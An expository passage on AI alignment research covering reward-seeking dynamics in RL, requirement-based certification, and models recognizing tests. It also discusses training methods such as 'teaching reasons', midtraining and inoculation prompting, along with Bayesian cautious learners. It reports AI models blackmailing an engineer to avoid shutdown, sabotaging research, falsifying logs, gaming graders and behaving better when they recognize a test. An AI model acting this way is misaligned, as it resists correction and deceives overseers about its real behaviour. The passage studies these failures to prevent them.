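An even simpler model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are N kinds of task. Each kind has its own habit that earns the full reward, and reward-seeking earns the full reward on all of them. Let s be the strength of reward-seeking and h the strength of a habit, and let the AI choose reward-seeking over the habit with odds of e^(s − h) to 1. Each rewarded use of a strategy adds a small amount δ to its strength.

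If p is the probability of reward-seeking, an attempt at a random task adds δp to s on average. It adds only δ(1 − p)/N to the strength of any particular habit, because only one task in N gives that habit any practice. Reward-seeking therefore gains on the habits whenever

p/(1 − p) > 1/N

If reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, it dies out with 100 kinds of task and takes over with 10,000. A tendency that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many kinds of task to take over, which is why the line is straight.

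The result depends heavily on assuming that the habits don't carry over to other tasks at all, that reward-seeking carries over completely, and that the AI always guesses correctly what the grader wants. The comparison also leaves out the motivation developers hope for, which is trying to do what they intend. That motivation works on every kind of task too, so a variety of tasks gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. If both always earn the same reward, the rule above favours whichever is more common at the start, because it gets more practice.

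Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies such "rich-get-richer" effects and how they depend on a model's state before reinforcement learning begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that reward can only strengthen motivations the model tries, so a motivation that never comes up in training can't become dominant, however much reward it would have earned.

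Errors by the grader can break the tie. When the grader rewards something the developers don't want, an agent that tracks the grader earns more reward than one that tracks the developers' intentions. This may matter more late in training. Many methods score each attempt against the average of other attempts at the same task, so when nearly all attempts succeed, strategies that earn equal rewards stop becoming more common. The remaining differences in reward, including those caused by the grader's errors, then decide which strategy spreads.

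Toy models can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make that strength measurable. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

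In the simplest case, a trait spreads because attempts that show it earn more reward. Suppose 10% of attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.6. If training weights each attempt by its reward, the share with such reasoning rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%, in one round. This rise could have different causes. Reasoning about the grader might help the agent exploit weak tests, or it might make the agent check its work more carefully. Better tests would remove the advantage only in the first case, so it is useful to measure the source of the advantage as well as how fast the trait spreads.

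The o3 checkpoints differ in how long they trained, so comparing them doesn't test the prediction about variety. Reward-seeking could grow with longer training even if the mix of tasks had no effect. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same amount on different numbers of task types, and then teach them opposite beliefs about the grader.

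## Ways to bring low loss and the intended objective closer together

Models with different aims can have the same training loss, so training further on that loss won't reliably select the aim developers want. Developers can instead replace the single average with many separate requirements, or change the training data so that SGD finds models that generalize differently. A more radical proposal is to keep many models and ask a person whenever the models disagree.

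### Many requirements in place of one average

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single loss with a family of requirements. They call this *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the branch of theory that produced the bounds for ERM. Each requirement has its own loss function ℓ, distribution D and threshold τ. For example, the railway company might require its detector to miss at most 2% of cows in fog. D then contains only photographs of cows in fog, ℓ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and τ is 0.02. The requirement counts just as much even if fog is rare on the line.

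The theory assumes a distribution T over requirements that represents what the developers want. They draw some requirements from T for training and hope that a model that meets these will also meet the rest. To measure whether it does, let r_t(f) be the expected loss of model f on requirement t. The penalty for missing the requirement is the square of the excess:

v_t(f) = max(0, r_t(f) − τ_t)²

The *mis-alignment gap* is the average penalty over all requirements in T minus the average penalty over the training requirements. Suppose a detector meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on a fifth of the requirements in T. Its gap is 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.018. A small gap alone is not enough, because a model that misses every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

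Measuring the gap takes a lot of data. The simplest method in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's paper needs about 14,000 fresh requirements and 560,000 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. This is partly because squaring turns random error into bias. If a model's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is one half, the true penalty is zero, but the penalty measured on ten examples averages 0.0125. A more elaborate method corrects for this bias with fewer examples, but halving the margin of error still takes about four times as many requirements.

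### A certificate from 120 requirements

Developers need far fewer requirements if they only have to decide whether to accept a finished model. Suppose they call a model bad if it misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, and they want at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. They can draw 120 fresh requirements from T, test the model on 35 fresh examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss on each requirement is within the threshold.

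If the model misses a requirement by more than 0.1, it can pass the test only if its average loss on the 35 examples is more than 0.1 below its expected loss. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2 × 35 × 0.1²) = exp(−0.7), just under one half. The test therefore catches such a miss at least half the time.

A bad model misses more than 5% of requirements by this much, so each random requirement exposes it with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. The chance that it passes all 120 is at most

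(1 − 0.025)^120 ≈ 0.048

The whole test uses 4,200 examples, however large the model is and however it was trained.

The 5% is the chance that a bad model passes, which differs from the chance that a passing model is bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate models are bad and 4.8% of those pass, while half of the 100 good ones pass. Then about 43 bad models and 50 good ones pass, so nearly half of the passing models are bad.

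A model can also meet every requirement and still fail a test. For example, each requirement might allow an error rate of 10%, and the model might have an error rate of 5% on each. A model fails a test if it makes four or more mistakes in 35 examples. This model has about a 10% chance of doing that on any one test, so it will almost certainly fail at least one of the 120 tests. A model with an error rate of 1% passes them all about 95% of the time.

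The certificate also gives weak protection against rare disasters. In this example, it allows error rates above 20% on up to 5% of requirements, and lowering that 5% to 0.1% takes about 6,000 test requirements. The certificate applies only to a model that developers fixed before drawing the test requirements, and repeated attempts weaken it. If they submit 14 bad models, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as one half.

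### Training on the requirements that fail

Minimizing the average loss over all requirements would bring back the original problem, because very good results on some could make up for failures on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore adjust the weights of the requirements in rounds:

1. Train a model with SGD on the weighted average of the losses, starting with equal weights.
2. Measure its loss on fresh examples of each requirement.
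3. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(η × (measured loss − threshold)), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and train again.

With η = 0.5, a requirement the model misses by 0.3 gains about 22% in weight relative to one it meets with 0.1 to spare. After ten such rounds, its weight is about seven times as large. The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random each time someone uses it.

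This resembles worst-group training with a threshold for each group. The collection is guaranteed to meet every training requirement on average, though a single model in it may not. The guarantee assumes that some model in the hypothesis class meets all the requirements by some margin, and that SGD comes close to the best model for every set of weights. For 100 requirements and a slack of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each training a model. That is a worst-case figure, and developers could presumably continue from the previous model instead of starting over, but the method is still far from practical for a large language model.

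The theorem also doesn't establish whether the collection will meet requirements it did not train on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements that would take and where T comes from. A thousand nearly identical requirements might omit something important, and no test on requirements drawn from T would reveal the omission. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but the agent might overlook the same things as the model.

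### Models that recognize tests

The certificate also holds only if the model behaves the same way on test examples as on similar examples in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 30% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of the test examples, its measured failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. In use, there is no test to recognize, so the rate is 30%. Adding more test examples would make the 3.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

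In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how such recognition arises. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a task's scenario, such as hidden tests or a monitor. During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had included no alignment tasks. Metagaming more broadly also increased on engineering tasks, and it increased even where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

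In one test, the model learned that a high score on some questions would block its deployment, and it talked about being evaluated more as training went on. This increase did not occur in a version where a low score would block deployment.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the test with the blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. So metagaming doesn't always produce good test results, partly because a model can guess wrongly what the grader wants.

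In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses and 0.01% of conversations with the coding agent Codex. Models seem to reason this way much less often in ordinary use than in alignment tests, although these figures come from different models and tasks.

One partial remedy is to build tests from real conversations, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. This works for common requests but not for emergencies that have never happened. Another partial remedy is to look inside the network for signs that the model recognizes a test. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, now prioritizes this kind of monitoring. Written reasoning is becoming less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude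 models without writing out its reasoning.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Developers can also keep the same loss and change the training examples. If many models fit the training data, different data may lead SGD to one that behaves better on other inputs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on a known failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional scenarios, Claude models acting as agents sometimes sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime, or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

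The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation. Although the training scenarios closely resembled the tests, this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The AI again resisted every time, but it more often explained its values. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

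The most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. It contained no scenarios resembling the tests, yet three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of such scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, while training directly on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on such held-out audits. Direct training can therefore make a model harder to assess, because the model stops misbehaving on the tests while much of the underlying problem remains.

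The AI made the same choice in both sets of scenarios, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that reasons matter. The evidence from the advice data is less clear, because the last step in preparing those data may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

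Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

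That last result does not cover reinforcement learning with a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Better examples can influence which model SGD finds among those with similar losses, but they help less when the loss favours the wrong model.

### Midtraining on a description of the intended behaviour

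*Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *model spec midtraining*, developers train the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, their description of how it should behave, before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. The documents are meant to affect what the model learns from the examples.

Suppose a railway agent learns from examples to refuse requests to switch off a warning signal. The examples fit both a rule of obeying the signalling manual and a concern for people on the track, which lead to different actions when the manual is wrong. Documents that explain the company's concern for people might cause the agent to learn that concern, rather than the rule, from the same fine-tuning examples. The documents change the inductive bias of fine-tuning without changing its loss.

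*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which applied this idea to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found that fine-tuning on chats instilled the desired traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data. This is encouraging, but because the result comes from the chat stage, it doesn't establish how much the documents contributed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a different kind of document, with a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action in some scenario. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

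On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the first two copies usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On one broad chat benchmark, the copy that had read about misbehaving AIs behaved better than the copy that had read about good ones. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind might make alignment more salient to the model. They also warn that such training could make a model better at recognizing tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behavior in actual use.

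OpenAI's result conflicts with *Teaching Claude Why* less than it may seem to. Anthropic's documents described the character Claude should have, and its models also had some safety training. In OpenAI's experiment too, the copy trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better on the blackmail test. But the experiment shows that positive stories about AI are not enough in general, and that success on questions resembling the documents is a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent.

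### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers know that their training data reward an unwanted behaviour but can't easily fix the data. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to behave this way to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

For example, suppose a model flatters users 20% of the time, and training on some set of ratings would raise this to 80%, an increase of 60 percentage points. If developers add "flatter the user" to the training prompts, the model might flatter users 75% of the time from the start, so training has only 5 points to add. Less of the habit should then carry over to prompts without the instruction. The same data can still teach useful skills, as long as the instruction does not also make the model show those skills from the start.

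Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical version of this argument in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025). They found that instructions worked better if they brought out more of the bad behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare instructions with little compute before starting a training run.

The main objection is that the model still learns the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, applied the method to the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" very rarely showed broad misalignment by default. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.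 A user who happens to mention code might therefore trigger behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

The method also depends on finding an instruction that works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out bad medical advice or emergent misalignment, perhaps because the original models refuse harmful requests. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers got more misalignment by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". They propose replacing the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters.

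Kutasov and colleagues describe the reverse method, in which they put an instruction to be ruthless before highly ethical answers. The instruction makes bad behaviour more likely, so training has to counteract it more strongly, and this lowered the rate of misbehaviour further. In both cases, an example's effect depends on how far it is from what the model would have done anyway.

### How well alignment training generalizes

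These results are only loosely consistent, and people at the same company emphasize different parts of them. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each of these failures already had public benchmarks, and this kind of search can't target a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

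Lindsey's statement is a judgement from experience with Claude, not a measurement, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% and 3%. It is also compatible with those figures, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the obvious training data generalized badly. Together they suggest that some data generalize much better than others, but that researchers mostly find out which by trying them. That is a problem in the most important cases, where researchers can't test the situation they care about.

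### Keeping many hypotheses in play

ERM returns one model, even if many others fit the data equally well and would act differently on new inputs. A Bayesian learner keeps them all and assigns each a probability. It usually then averages their predictions, but a cautious learner can also use their disagreement as a warning.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described such a learner in 2021. It imitates a person and considers every hypothesis about that person whose probability is above some threshold. It takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do. Suppose a railway agent has three plausible hypotheses about what a human operator would do when a signal fails.

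| Hypothesis | Brake | Continue | Switch off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| What the agent does | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The agent asks the operator the remaining 90% of the time. If A is true, the operator will probably brake, and each such answer lowers the odds of C relative to A by a factor of 16. Three of them lower the odds by a factor of about 4,000. Once C falls below the threshold, the lowest probabilities are 70% for braking and 20% for continuing, so the agent asks only 10% of the time.

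As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the agent never takes an action with a higher probability than the operator would. A deceptive hypothesis can remain plausible for years by predicting ordinary behaviour perfectly until a critical moment. When it then predicts a terrible action, its prediction differs from that of the true hypothesis, so the agent asks the operator.

The learner might wrongly discard the true hypothesis after a run of misleading data. If that hypothesis starts with probability w and the threshold is α, the chance that its probability ever falls below the threshold is at most α/w. For w equal to one in a million and α equal to one in a billion, that chance is at most one in 1,000. But a threshold that low can leave an enormous number of hypotheses in play, and the agent has to ask whenever any of them disagrees. The guarantee does not apply if the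 truth was never among the hypotheses.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, which applies similar ideas to a system that does not act. One part produces theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

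A plain average over theories can hide a serious warning. If three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they put the risk of an action at 0%, 10% and 90%, the average risk is only 1.8%. In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derived bounds on the true risk by searching for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. A guardrail that counts the third theory as plausible would block the action, but it may also block many harmless ones, because for almost any action some theory with a probability of 1% predicts disaster.

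### The cost of Bayesian caution

The most common objection from alignment researchers is that nobody will build systems this way. Exact Bayesian inference over a rich class of models is infeasible, and with any realistic amount of computation, a local search such as SGD produces a more capable model. Developers will therefore use SGD, which returns a single model and leaves no other hypotheses to compare it with. If the search finds a deceptive model first, having the right model elsewhere in the class doesn't help.

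One answer is that any method that learns well from limited data must somewhat resemble Bayesian inference, and that developers could approximate a set of plausible hypotheses by running SGD several times from different starting points. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 often disagreed on unusual photographs, which suggests that this could sometimes work. But networks trained in the same way tend to make similar mistakes. If every copy of the CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right, they would all have agreed on the wrong action, and the system would not have asked for help. Training ten copies also takes ten times as much compute as training one.

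Another approach is to use SGD to train a network to ask when it is unsure. Developers would generate many artificial worlds, reward correct predictions, penalize confident mistakes, and give a neutral score for asking. If a deceptive model can tell that its prediction is false, the system must contain the information needed to spot the danger, so a network of similar power might learn to use that information for caution. Critics reply that the honest use of the information may be much harder for SGD to find, and that rewarding caution doesn't guarantee a cautious model. Like other training in artificial environments, this approach also works best if the model can't tell the artificial worlds from the real one.

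Scientist AI has a similar weakness, because its designers also plan to approximate the probabilities with neural networks. Bengio argues that more computation should make those approximations more accurate, whereas more optimization of a flawed reward can make an agent worse. This is an advantage if the correct probabilities are the optimum of the training objective. But the networks could still make large errors on rare questions while their average error is low, including on whether an unprecedented action is dangerous.

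The objection about cost is weaker for guardrails than for complete agents. A guardrail doesn't have to be as good at writing software as the agent it checks, and developers can reserve it for the few actions that could do irreversible damage. But it does have to predict the effects of those actions, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable.
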